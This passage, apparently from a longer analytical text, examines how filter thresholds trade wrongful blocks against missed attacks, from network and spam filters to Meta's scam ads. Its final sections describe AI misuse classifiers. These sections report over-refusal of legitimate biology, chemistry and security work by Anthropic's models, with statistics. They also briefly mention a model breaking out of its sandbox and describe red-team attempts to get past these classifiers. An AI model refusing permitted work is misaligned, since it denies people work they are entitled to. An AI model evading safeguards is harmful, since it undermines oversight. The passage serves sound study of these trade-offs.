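A platform can also vary its strictness over time, as Stripe's Radar does when thieves start testing cards. *Adaptive Defense Against Various Network Attacks*, a 2005 paper by Zou, Duffield and colleagues, proposes a general method for doing this and applies it to a flood of connection requests with forged return addresses. A filter can spot many forgeries because they have travelled a different number of steps through the network than requests from the real address would. But routes change, so a strict filter also drops legitimate requests.

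The filter first has to estimate how much of the traffic is malicious. If it drops a share s of all requests, wrongly blocks a share w of legitimate ones and misses a share f of malicious ones, the base rate is

b = (s − w) / (1 − f − w).

For example, if a filter drops 22% of requests when w is 5% and f is 10%, about 20% of the traffic is malicious. The filter then picks the setting for the next half-minute that minimises the expected cost per request, λ(1 − b)w + bf. As b rises, missed attacks matter more and the best setting becomes stricter.

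In simulations with changing attacks, this method let in more legitimate requests than a fixed filter did when attacks were very light or heavy, because the fixed setting suited only one level of attack. Zou and colleagues also tested a version that switches the filter off whenever the server can handle the load without it. Their server could hold 200 unfinished connections and received 1,000 legitimate requests every 30 seconds. Given the times they assumed for each kind of request, it could also handle up to about 120 malicious requests in the same period without a filter. Below that level, any legitimate request the filter blocked would be lost for no benefit.

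Zou and colleagues used the same idea against worms, programs that spread by trying to connect to computers at random. A filter can block a computer once its failed connections outnumber its successful ones by a set limit, W. They chose W to minimise λ/W + WZ, where Z is the number of attempts per second to reach unused addresses, which indicates how active worms are. The best value of W is √(λ/Z). With λ at 1,000, the filter would allow 10 excess failures when Z is 10, but only one when Z is 1,000. On a recording of the Slammer worm, which peaked at about 1,000 attempts per second, this varying limit let through fewer of the worm's attempts at the peak than a fixed limit of 4.

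Zou and colleagues warned that an attacker might manipulate an adaptive filter into blocking legitimate traffic. A burst of simple, obvious attacks could make the filter so strict that it turned away customers. A company can reduce this risk by limiting how strict the filter may become without an employee's approval, but the filter would then respond more slowly to a real surge of attacks.

### When to relax a defence

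Companies often tighten their defences during an attack and don't loosen them afterwards. *Toward an Evidence-based Design for Reactive Security Policies and Mechanisms* (Katz and Livshits, 2016) argues that companies should relax defences as attacks subside. Old rules still cause false alarms and use computing time after the attacks they were meant to stop have become rare. When Katz and Livshits scanned a file with the antivirus program ClamAV, scanning time rose in proportion to the number of known threats the program looked for.

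Attacks may have stopped only because a defence works, so their absence doesn't prove that the defence is useless. Katz and Livshits therefore suggest applying an old rule to a random sample of traffic instead of switching it off. This preserves some deterrence and lets the company notice if the attack returns. They recommend a minimum sampling rate for every rule, with higher minimums for rules against more damaging attacks.

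They tested the idea in simulations that used the dates on which 3,029 detection rules entered and left a public collection over nearly nine years. Every three simulated days, a program reset how often to apply each rule. On average, this removed about 20% of false alarms (9.2 million) and lost about 12% of correct detections (8.1 million). On those averages, the change is worthwhile only if a false alarm costs at least 0.87 times as much as a missed attack, which is unlikely for most malware. But the averages cover a range of assumed costs, and the program relaxed the rules less when missed attacks were expensive.

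The simulation also left out the main danger of relaxing a defence, which is that attackers may come back when they find a rule switched off. Each simulated attack faded along a fixed curve, whatever the defender did. Katz and Livshits showed that a computer could usually recalculate the sampling rates in under two and a half minutes, so the damage a returning attack did before the defender responded would depend mostly on how soon the sample revealed it. If a company applies a rule to 1% of traffic, it has a 63% chance of seeing at least one of the first 100 attacks. That may be soon enough for spam, but it would be too late for an attack that needs to succeed only once.

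## When the company that sets the filter does not bear the losses

A company can use the threshold rule to minimise its own losses, but some of the harm from a filter's errors falls on other people. Users who believe a fraudulent ad on a social network may lose their savings, and a charity loses donations when an email provider files its appeal as spam. Economists call such a loss an external cost, because whoever causes it does not pay it. A company that ignores external costs can pick the threshold that is best for itself and leave society as a whole worse off.

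### How an external cost changes the best threshold

The best threshold for blocking ads depends on whose losses count. Suppose an advertising platform loses $19 in profit when it blocks an honest ad, and the advertiser loses $21 in sales. When the platform runs a scam ad, it loses only $1, because complaints and the risk of a fine cost it slightly more than the scammer pays, but the scam's victims lose $100 on average.

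| Losses counted | Wrongful block | Missed scam | λ | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform only | $19 | $1 | 19 | 95% |
| Platform and victims | $19 | $101 | 0.19 | 16% |
| Platform and honest advertisers | $40 | $1 | 40 | 98% |
| All three | $40 | $101 | 0.40 | 28% |

Blocking 1,000 ads that are each 60% likely to be scams would cost the platform $7,600. Running them costs it $600, so it runs them and is $7,000 better off. For all three groups together, running the ads costs $60,600, while blocking them would cost $16,000. The platform's choice therefore leaves the three groups $44,600 worse off in total, ignoring whatever the scammers gain.

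An external cost can also make a filter too strict. Suppose an email provider loses 1 cent when spam reaches an inbox and 2 cents when it hides a real message. To minimize its own losses, it should hide any message more than 67% likely to be spam. If the sender of a hidden message loses another 30 cents, the best threshold for the provider and the sender together is 97%.

Advertising platforms also earn money from scammers, who pay for their ads. If a scam ad brings in more than it costs the platform in complaints and fines, the platform profits from missing it. One of Elkan's two conditions for a sensible cost matrix then fails, and a platform seeking only profit would let every ad through.

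### Meta's threshold for banning advertisers

The best-documented case is Meta's handling of scam ads on Facebook and Instagram, which Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters reported in late 2025 from internal company documents. In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called this estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said it counted many legitimate ads. According to Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem*, the company said the true share was below 10% but did not provide another figure. A narrower internal estimate found that Meta showed ads with clear signs of fraud 15 billion times a day and earned about $7 billion a year from them.

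Meta's systems had already flagged many of the advertisers responsible. But Reuters reported that the company banned an advertiser only if those systems calculated at least a 95% chance of fraud. By the inference described earlier, Meta was giving one wrongly banned advertiser the same weight as 19 scammers left in business.

That inference assumes that the scores are calibrated, which nobody outside Meta can check. Meta also charged suspects below the threshold more for their ads, which gave it a third option besides banning them or doing nothing. Suppose the higher price halves the harm a scammer does and costs Meta nothing when the suspect is honest. A 95% threshold for bans would then imply a λ of 9.5, not 19. Meta can also remove individual ads without banning the advertiser, and Stone said it had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025 by early November.

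In 2024, Meta also let a small advertiser collect at least eight flags for financial fraud before blocking it, and some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes. Leniency towards big spenders makes sense for Meta, which loses more revenue if it bans one by mistake, but it is worse for users because a fraudulent advertiser who spends more also reaches more victims. Four fraudulent campaigns that Meta removed in 2025 had been bringing in $67 million a month.

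Some scams would have stayed up at any threshold because they did not break Meta's rules. When police in Singapore sent the company 146 scams, its staff found that only 23% violated its policies. The rest included fake concert tickets and job ads from people pretending to represent large technology companies.

### Higher prices for suspected scammers

Advertisers on Meta's platforms compete in auctions to show their ads. In 2024 Meta introduced "penalty bids", which make suspected scammers pay more than other advertisers to win. The suspects then win fewer auctions and earn less from each ad.

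Charging suspect advertisers higher prices resembles the friction described in the previous section, except that a platform earns nothing from a CAPTCHA, while Meta earns more from each suspect ad that still runs. According to the documents, the higher prices offset some of the revenue lost from selling fewer scam ads. A platform that charges suspects more has less reason to find out whether they are scammers.

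Stone said that the policy was meant to reduce scam advertising, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. If so, Meta did not profit from the policy overall, though it may still have lost less than it would have by banning the same advertisers.

Higher prices may also drive away honest advertisers who are wrongly suspected, while scammers stay. Suppose an honest shop gets back $1.20 for each dollar it spends on ads and a scammer gets back $3. If Meta then charges both $1.50 for the same ads, the shop loses money and stops advertising, but the scammer still gets back twice what it spends. A price rise works best against scammers with thin margins, and Meta has published nothing on how many of them there are.

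### The limit on lost revenue

According to a document from February 2025, Meta also barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue in the first half of that year. Reuters calculated that this came to about $135 million out of $90 billion. Stone replied that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

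In Meta's anti-scraping system, the budgets cover harm to activity that Meta wants to keep. Its budget for blocking scam ads covered all lost revenue, and the manager in charge noted that this included revenue from both scam ads and "benign" ads blocked by mistake. A dollar lost by correctly blocking a scammer therefore used up as much of the budget as a dollar lost by wrongly blocking an honest shop.

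The $135 million limit looks small compared with the revenue at stake. According to a November 2024 document, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads with a "higher legal risk", such as those impersonating a celebrity or a brand. Even a team that made no mistakes could have removed less than 4% of that revenue before reaching the limit.

Other documents support Stone's view that the 0.15% limit did not apply to everything Meta did. After a meeting with Mark Zuckerberg in October 2024, executives aimed to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, and then to 5.8% in 2027. The first cut, of 2.8 percentage points, is far larger than 0.15%, although growth in other advertising could account for part of it. The two figures are compatible if the limit applied only to one team or if Meta expected most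 of the reduction to come from other measures.

### Fines that cost less than the ads earn

According to Reuters, Meta was certain it would be fined over scam ads and expected the fines to reach up to $1 billion. The November 2024 document concluded that six months' revenue from the legally riskiest ads would almost certainly exceed the cost of any settlement. It also stated that Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulators were about to. Stone denied that this was company policy.

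Comparing total fines with total revenue somewhat exaggerates Meta's incentive to tolerate scams. If Meta removes a scam ad, the next bidder in the auction takes the space, so the company loses only the difference in price. Scams may also make users trust all ads less, which would lower what honest advertisers are willing to pay.

Even a large fine may leave the threshold unchanged. If Meta expects to pay $1 billion however many scam ads it blocks, blocking one more ad does not reduce the fine. A penalty changes the best threshold only if it grows with the number of missed attacks.

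Meta's main evidence of progress is that user reports of scam ads fell by 58% over 18 months, according to Stone. Reports are an imperfect measure for the same reason complaints are. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these. Platformer questions how much a decline in reports shows when the company fails to act on so many. Those reports were about messages, not ads, but people who get no response when they report messages may stop reporting ads too. The decline could also reflect a real fall in the number of scam ads.

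### Banned ads from China

Meta's experience with Chinese advertisers comes closest to a test of stricter enforcement. China blocks Facebook and Instagram but lets its companies advertise on them abroad, and Meta earned over $18 billion from those companies in 2024. Meta calculated that about 19% of this money came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. A new anti-fraud team then cut the share to 9% in the second half of 2024.

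At 2024 sales, ten percentage points of Meta's revenue from China are worth about $1.8 billion a year. That is 1.1% of its total revenue, or seven times the 0.15% limit of early 2025. In late 2024, according to one document, Meta asked the team to pause its work after a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck". Meta later disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 banned ads again made up about 16% of its revenue from China.

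Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg did not order its closure, but had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. He also said that Meta had blocked or removed 46 million ads from its Chinese business partners in 18 months, usually before users saw them. The rise and fall in the share suggest that Meta could have kept it well below 16% if it had been willing to lose the revenue, though the team may not have caused the whole change, since fraudsters may have changed their methods at the same time.

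Protection against wrongful blocks also helped the scammers. Meta sells most of its ads in China through 11 large agencies. When its systems flagged an ad from one of them, the ad kept running until an employee reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. According to one document, this gave scammers enough time to achieve their aims. In a sample from May 2025, 800 accounts placed $28 million of rule-breaking ads in a month, and more than three quarters of the spending came from accounts with this protection. When an employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies behind these accounts, a colleague replied that "the revenue impact is too high", and the team proposed closing accounts responsible for only $2.8 million.

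### Verifying every advertiser

A platform can also reduce scams without lowering its threshold by checking who its advertisers are. Otherwise, a banned scammer can return under a new name within minutes. According to another Reuters report, reprinted by Carrier Management, Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion and could lose it up to 4.8% of its revenue, or $7.9 billion at its 2024 revenue. Meta chose to verify all advertisers only where the law required it.

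Much of that lost revenue would not be a loss to society. In Meta's tests in places that required verification, scam ads immediately fell by as much as 29%. If banned ads of all kinds fell by 29% worldwide, and if they made up 10.1% of revenue, their decline would account for 2.9 of the 4.8 percentage points. The rest would come from other advertisers who failed or refused the check, some of them honest. This estimate is rough because the 29% is a maximum and Stone says the 10.1% is too high.

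A large penalty for each ad can change a company's decision. In 2024, Taiwan's regulators told Meta to verify all advertisers or pay $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's entire profit in Taiwan, and Meta complied. Under the threshold rule, if refusing an honest ad costs Meta $1,000, a $180,000 fine would make it worth refusing any unverified ad with more than a 0.6% chance of being a scam. With a fine that large, checking advertisers' identities is much cheaper than relying on a filter.

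Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs said that stricter rules had cut investment scam ads by 96% and ads with stolen identities by 94% over a year. These figures are much higher than Meta's 29%, partly because they cover particular kinds of scam. Taiwan had also built a website for reporting ads and an AI system to scan them, so verification alone may not explain the declines.

Some of the improvement came from shifting scam ads to other countries. Many scammers advertise in several countries at once, and when Meta blocked their ads in Taiwan, its system showed them more often elsewhere. According to a document from March 2025, the revenue moved to the remaining countries and the harm would too. In the filtering game, the attacker switched to the engineer when the company protected only its accountant, whereas here Meta's software made the switch for the attackers. When one country acts alone,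 harm therefore falls by less worldwide than it does in that country.

Stone called verification "not a silver bullet" and said it works best alongside more effective tools. Scammers can also buy or steal verified accounts. Meta has still moved towards verification. Verified advertisers provided 55% of its ad revenue in 2024 and 70% by late 2025, and The Next Web's *Meta projected $16 billion in scam ad revenue* (2026) reports a target of 90% by the end of 2026. Google said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of its advertisers. Meta's share of revenue is a different measure from Google's share of advertisers, because a few large companies account for much of the revenue and scammers are more common among small, new accounts.

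Regulators may misjudge how well a company removes scams if they rely on what they can see. Japan considered a verification rule but did not impose it. While it was deciding, Meta's staff repeatedly searched the company's public ad library in the ways they thought officials would, and deleted the scams they found. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said this was not misleading because Meta also removed the ads from its platforms. But the results of those searches would still have improved more than the platform as a whole.

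### Lawsuits and the European case

Several plaintiffs now want courts to make Meta pay for users' losses. The Consumer Federation of America, a nonprofit, sued Meta in Washington, D.C., on April 21, 2026. Its lawyers at Tech Justice Law say on their page *Consumer Federation of America v. Meta Platforms, Inc* that Meta misled users about Facebook's safety while it profited from scam ads.

Meta's *Defendant’s Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed in June, asks the court to dismiss the case. Meta argues that Facebook users have agreed to sue only in California, so the federation cannot sue on their behalf in Washington. It also relies on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law that generally protects websites from liability for what other people post, and adds that it never promised perfect enforcement. MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads*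 (2026) reports that in late July, when the motion was still pending, the federation was urging the judge to reject these arguments.

Santa Clara County in California sued Meta on May 11, 2026, on behalf of all the state's residents. According to Insurance Journal's *California County Suing Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026), the county accuses Meta of false advertising and unfair business practices, and seeks money for victims and an order to change those practices. The Miami Herald reports that the 0.15% limit is part of the county's case, and that law professor Eric Goldman expects Meta may invoke Section 230 here too. Meta called the claims misleading and said it would fight them, according to KTVU's *Santa Clara County sues Meta, alleging tech giant profited from scam ads*. No court appears to have decided yet whether Meta is liable in either case.

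Investors who lost money to scam ads have had mixed results in court. In March 2026 a federal judge in California rejected Meta's Section 230 defence in one such case, because the investors had plausibly claimed that the scammers made their ads with Meta's own AI tools (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Set to Face Fraudulent Pennystock Scam Advertisement Claims*, 2026). But a federal judge in the same state threw out a proposed class action over those tools, ruling that federal securities law barred its state-law claims (Law360, *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams*). Two similar suits, over losses of nearly $30 million, failed for the same reason (Law360, *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now*).

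The European Union may impose a much larger penalty. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to assess the risk of scam ads properly or take effective measures against them. The Commission suggested steps such as verifying advertisers. Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026), citing the Associated Press, reports that Meta "firmly" rejected the findings. Meta can still contest them before the Commission makes a final decision.

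The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual revenue. On Meta's 2024 revenue that would be $9.9 billion, about ten times the fines the company had expected and more than the $7 billion a year it earned from the most suspicious ads. The actual fine could be far smaller, but a credible risk of such a large fine would weaken the argument that tolerating scams is cheaper than stopping them.

### Gmail and political email

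When a spam filter blocks an email, the sender often loses more than the email provider. A campaign whose email to a million supporters would have raised $20,000 loses nearly all of that money if the email lands in their spam folders. The provider loses at most the goodwill of a few users who notice.

American Republicans have accused Google of filtering their fundraising messages unfairly. Their main evidence is a 2022 study by Hassan Iqbal, Muhammad Shahzad and colleagues at North Carolina State University. The researchers opened 102 accounts with Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo before the 2020 election and signed them up for messages from candidates of both parties. The share of messages Gmail marked as spam was about 59 percentage points higher for Republicans than for Democrats. Outlook and Yahoo marked a larger share of Democratic messages as spam, by about 20 and 14 points respectively.

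The Republican National Committee sued Google in October 2022. It claimed that Gmail sent nearly all the committee's messages to spam for a few days at the end of each month, when donations were normally highest. Google denied any political motive and said that its filter responds to users' behaviour, such as how often they mark a sender's messages as spam. A federal judge in California dismissed the suit in 2023, partly because of Section 230, and dismissed a revised version in 2024. The Federal Election Commission also rejected a Republican complaint after finding that Google ran the filter for commercial reasons. In August 2025, Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, warned Google that partisan filtering might break consumer protection law.

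The gap between the parties in the study is too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that Google favoured one of them. If one party's campaigns write more often or send to people who never signed up, more recipients will report them, and a filter with the same threshold for everyone will block more of their mail. A better test would compare the two parties' wrongful-block rates. In the study, every account had signed up for every message, so each blocked message was arguably blocked wrongly. But nobody was reading the mail, and Gmail's filter learns partly from its users. Shahzad told *The Washington Post* that the bias in Gmail almost disappeared once the accounts were in use, while the biases in Outlook and Yahoo did not.

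That finding makes deliberate bias less likely, but campaigns lose donations either way, because supporters who never open the spam folder never correct the filter. However, campaigns also tend to send more email than people want to read, because one more email costs them almost nothing and might bring in money, while the annoyance falls on the recipients.

In 2022 Google tried giving more weight to senders' interests. With the Federal Election Commission's approval, it ran a pilot in which emails from registered campaigns could bypass the spam filter unless a user objected. Most public comments on the plan opposed it, and Google ended the pilot in early 2023.

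### Charging companies for their errors

The most direct remedy for an external cost is to make the company pay it. Since October 2024, Britain has required banks and other payment firms to refund customers who are tricked into sending money to fraudsters, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. A bank can deduct up to £100 and refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, which gives customers some reason to stay careful. Neither exception applies to vulnerable people.

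A bank's best threshold can depend heavily on how much of the fraud losses it bears. Suppose a bank loses £20 when it wrongly stops a payment of £1,000. If a missed fraud costs it only £5 in handling complaints, it should stop payments that are more than 80% likely to be fraudulent. If it must refund half the loss, or £500, the threshold falls to about 4%.

Such a bank will also stop many more honest payments. Britain has made this easier by letting banks hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than before while they investigate. A customer who is buying a house could suffer badly from a delay that costs the bank almost nothing.

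The advertising example also shows that charging a company for only one kind of error can replace a filter that is too lax with one that is too strict. If the platform had to pay victims their $100, its best threshold would fall from 95% to 16%, below the 28% that is best for everyone, because honest advertisers would still bear their own $21 loss. The platform would choose 28% only if it also had to compensate the advertisers it wrongly blocked.

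Liability also works best when it falls on whoever can prevent the loss most cheaply. Britain's rules make banks refund victims, but many scams start elsewhere. According to Reuters, a British regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54% of payment scam losses in 2023. Banks see only the payment, often after the victim has come to trust the scammer, while a platform can stop the ad that starts the scam. As long as platforms pay nothing towards the refunds, these losses remain external costs for them.

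EU negotiators agreed in November 2025 on rules that would change this. A platform that had been told about fraudulent content and had not removed it would have to repay banks for refunding victims. According to Reuters, an internal Meta estimate put the cost of being liable for users' scam losses in Europe and Britain at up to $9.3 billion. A platform liable only for scams it has been told about has a strong reason to act on reports, possibly including false ones, but less reason to look for scams itself.

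Mandatory verification doesn't require a court or regulator to trace each loss to a particular ad, and an identity check can catch scammers whose ads look harmless. Its weakness is that every advertiser has to go through it. One firm quoted Meta at least $20 per advertiser, which is trivial for a large company but may put off someone who wants to spend $30 promoting a village fair. A company that has verified its advertisers also has no further legal reason to improve its filter, unless it remains liable for the scams that get through.

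Appeals address the other error, wrongful blocks. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform must explain most restrictions to the people it restricts and let them complain free of charge. They can also take the dispute to an independent body, and if they win, the platform pays the fees. Wrongful blocks therefore cost the platform a little money, but probably not enough by itself to change a threshold, since the fees don't cover the sales an advertiser loses while waiting and many people never appeal.

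People also can't appeal a block they don't know about. A suspended advertiser finds out at once, but a sender whose message goes to a spam folder usually doesn't. For email, published standards may be more useful than appeals. Since 2024, Gmail has told bulk senders to offer an easy way to unsubscribe and to keep the share of their messages that users report as spam below 0.3%. Senders can look up their own rate. A campaign that stays below the limit but whose messages still end up in spam folders at least has evidence for a complaint.

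## What safeguards cost the sellers of AI models

Companies that sell access to AI models must decide how strict to be, just as email providers and shops do. Nearly everyone who asks a chatbot about viruses or software flaws has a good reason, but a few people want to make a weapon or break into a computer. The companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and some also use a misuse classifier, a separate filter that scores prompts and answers for signs of danger. Stricter settings cause more over-refusal, where the model or classifier rejects a legitimate request. The classifier also uses computing power and can delay answers.

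### What the first Constitutional Classifiers cost

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has published unusually detailed figures for these costs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters based on a "constitution", a written list of what users may ask for, such as help with school chemistry, and what they may not, such as help buying restricted chemicals. A language model uses the list to write many example conversations of both kinds, and the filters are trained on these.

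One classifier checks the prompt and another checks the answer. The second updates its score after each token (a word or part of a word) and cuts the answer off if the score passes the threshold. This lets users start reading before the answer is complete.

Sharma and colleagues in effect used an enforcement budget to set the thresholds. They tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most attacks within three limits on wrongful blocks. One limit was 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Another was 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful.

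The researchers then ran the system on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. With so few extra refusals, the true increase could easily be 0.2 or 0.5 points. Applying the cost of each token to a sample of real queries, they estimated that the system added 23.7% to the computation. The model with classifiers blocked over 95% of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14% without them.

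These low costs are for a different version from the one that human testers attacked, which was a prototype far too strict to sell. Anthropic had offered outsiders up to $15,000 to find one method that would get detailed answers to ten dangerous questions. Anthropic estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and nobody succeeded.

| Version | Forbidden topics | Refusals on Claude.ai | Test |
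|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | About 44% of traffic | Over 3,000 hours of attacks by people |
| Improved | The same | About 1.7% of traffic | A sample of prompts from those attacks |
| Improved | Chemical weapons only | 0.38 points more than without classifiers | Automated attacks |

No version in the table has both the 3,000-hour record and the low refusal rate. The improved classifiers stopped more of the sampled prompts than the prototype did, but nobody had written those prompts to get past the improved classifiers.

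### How the next design cut both costs

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's second design. Anthropic first replaced the two classifiers with one that judges the answer together with the question. This was harder to fool but took 50% more computation. Anthropic then added a first stage that uses little computation to check every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to a second stage that uses more. The first stage can raise many false alarms because each one adds only a little computation and doesn't cause a refusal.

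In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the AI model already computes while writing its answer. For one openly available model, the researchers calculate that a probe needs about 20,000 times less computation per token than a small separate classifier. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. The table compares the designs. A "serious weakness" is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

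| Design | Added computation (first design = 100) | Real queries refused | Serious weaknesses found per 100,000 test attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100 | 0.073% | 1.9 |
| One classifier for both together | 150 | 0.038% | 0.9 |
| Two stages | 28 | 0.036% | 0.9 |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.5 |

If the first design still added 23.7% to the computation needed to run a model, the last one would add less than 1%.

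The fall in refusals is harder to judge. Anthropic measured the 0.05% rate in December 2025 by having the system score a month of real traffic in the background. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with the earlier 0.38%, which suggests a nearly eightfold improvement, but the 0.38% came from other models and a different list of forbidden topics. In their own table, the first design refused only 0.073% of queries, so the like-for-like improvement is about a third. The final version refused slightly more queries from honest users than the two-stage system without a probe, but it needed only an eighth of the computation.

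The final version also looks harder to attack. Testers found only one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, compared with an average of 3.7 expected at the first design's rate. But a single case is weak evidence of a lower rate, because testers would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance even if the rate hadn't changed.

### Why biologists and security researchers meet the most refusals

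Refusals affect some users much more than others. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers raised the refusal rate more noticeably for questions about chemistry. If chemistry made up 2% of conversations and accounted for all the extra refusals, an overall rise of 0.38 percentage points would mean that the classifiers refused 19% of chemistry conversations. Chemists, like Meta's "power users", would then be treated badly with little effect on the overall figures.

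Biology and cybersecurity are the hardest subjects because professionals need much of the same information as attackers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the germ they want to protect people against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. In cybersecurity, companies hire penetration testers to break into their own networks, and a tester may ask for attack code in the same words as a criminal. When two requests are identical, even a better classifier can't tell them apart without information about who is asking.

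When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions, expecting that many of them would be harmless. The company says that misuse could be catastrophic, and that the alternative was to delay the model for weeks or months while it improved the classifier that decides what to block.

Users soon complained. Silicon Canals reported that Fable 5, when asked what a prion is (a misfolded protein that causes brain disease), handed the question to a weaker model. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published by Interconnects, quoted early Anthropic data showing that more than 95% of sessions never triggered a handover. If biologists accounted for a few percent of sessions, that figure could hold even if nearly every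 session of every biologist triggered one.

Two sets of test results give a better idea of what professionals lose. The first comes from Fable 5.1, the September 2026 version, and Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Mythos solved 60.9% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming skill, and Fable 55.8%. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) blames the gap on cybersecurity safeguards that interrupted tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. If so, honest programmers lose about one in twelve of the tasks that the model could otherwise have done. Some of the gap could be due to chance, because Anthropic gives a margin of error of about 4 points for a related test.

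The second set comes from *BioFirewall* (2026), which tested whether AI models can screen genetic sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 38% of benign sequences and 83% of toxins, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 7% and 76%. The difference on toxins could be chance, so Opus 4.8 was probably about as cautious with toxins while refusing less than a fifth as many benign sequences. If one sequence in 100 were a toxin, about 90% of Opus 4.8's refusals would still concern benign sequences, as would 98% of Sonnet 5's. Screening is itself a defence against misuse, so refusing to assess a real toxin can leave it undetected unless the screener treats each refusal as a warning.

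### A weaker answer instead of a refusal

Fable usually passes a suspicious request to a less capable model. Anthropic calls this a fallback. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) lists cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model as possible triggers at launch. A fallback resembles friction because an honest user still gets something useful.

Being able to fall back on a weaker model changes the best thresholds. Suppose that refusing an honest request is a hundredth as bad for the company as answering a harmful one (λ = 0.01). If the company can only answer or refuse, it should refuse any request more than 1% likely to be harmful. Now suppose it can also use a weaker model that gives honest users 80% of the value of the main model and attackers only 10% of the help. By the formulas for a check, it should use the weaker model for requests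 more than 0.2% likely to be harmful, and refuse only those above 7.4%. It should therefore interfere with many more requests but refuse far fewer.

Anthropic also blocks some requests that it thinks are very probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. According to its technical report on Fable 5.1, it widened this margin in cybersecurity because the model was more capable. The threshold rule supports that reasoning if a more capable model only makes missed attacks more harmful. But a more capable model also makes each refusal a greater loss to the honest user, who would have received a better answer.

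Anthropic has since removed many of the blocks. In August 2026 it rewrote the biology constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, and biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Anthropic said the model was still unusable for professional biology research and drug development because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered fallbacks. With Fable 5.1, the cybersecurity safeguards intervened about 60% less often per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Fable 5.2, released in November, cut cybersecurity blocks by another 60% and biology blocks by 40%, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). If these cuts applied to the same kinds of traffic, Fable 5.2 would block about 84% fewer cybersecurity requests and 91% fewer biology requests than Fable 5 originally did.

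Part of this improvement came from a change in the rules. Fable 5.1 lets any user look for flaws in software, which Fable 5 had blocked, so those requests stopped counting as misuse. Such a change can be sensible, but it doesn't show that the classifier got better at telling attackers from defenders. Anthropic says the safeguards in Fable 5.2 are as robust as those in 5.1. If so, the company has shifted its trade-off curve. However, it has published only the fall in blocks.

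Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) presents the September release as both a better model and a response to customers' concerns. That suggests Anthropic was losing goodwill by refusing legitimate requests, though these figures don't show how many customers left.

### One model with two thresholds

A company that checks who its customers are can refuse fewer professionals without helping more attackers. Suppose criminals send one in 1,000 requests for attack code when anybody can ask, but only one in 100,000 when the company has checked the customer's identity and job. If a request contains wording that is 50 times as common in criminals' requests as in other people's, the chance that it is malicious is about 5% for a stranger and 0.05% for a vetted customer. A company that blocks requests above a 1% chance of harm should therefore block the stranger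 and help the customer. Applying that same 1% limit to everyone means setting a much higher threshold on the classifier's score for vetted customers.

Anthropic sells its best model in two versions with different safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks penetration testing, the writing of attack code and most biology research. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards in their field.

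OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has more than two levels of access. It started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026, and *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. People who prove their identity face fewer obstacles when they use the ordinary models for security work. Those who also show that they are professional defenders can ask for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse fewer requests. It will, for example, help look for flaws in a compiled program without its source code.

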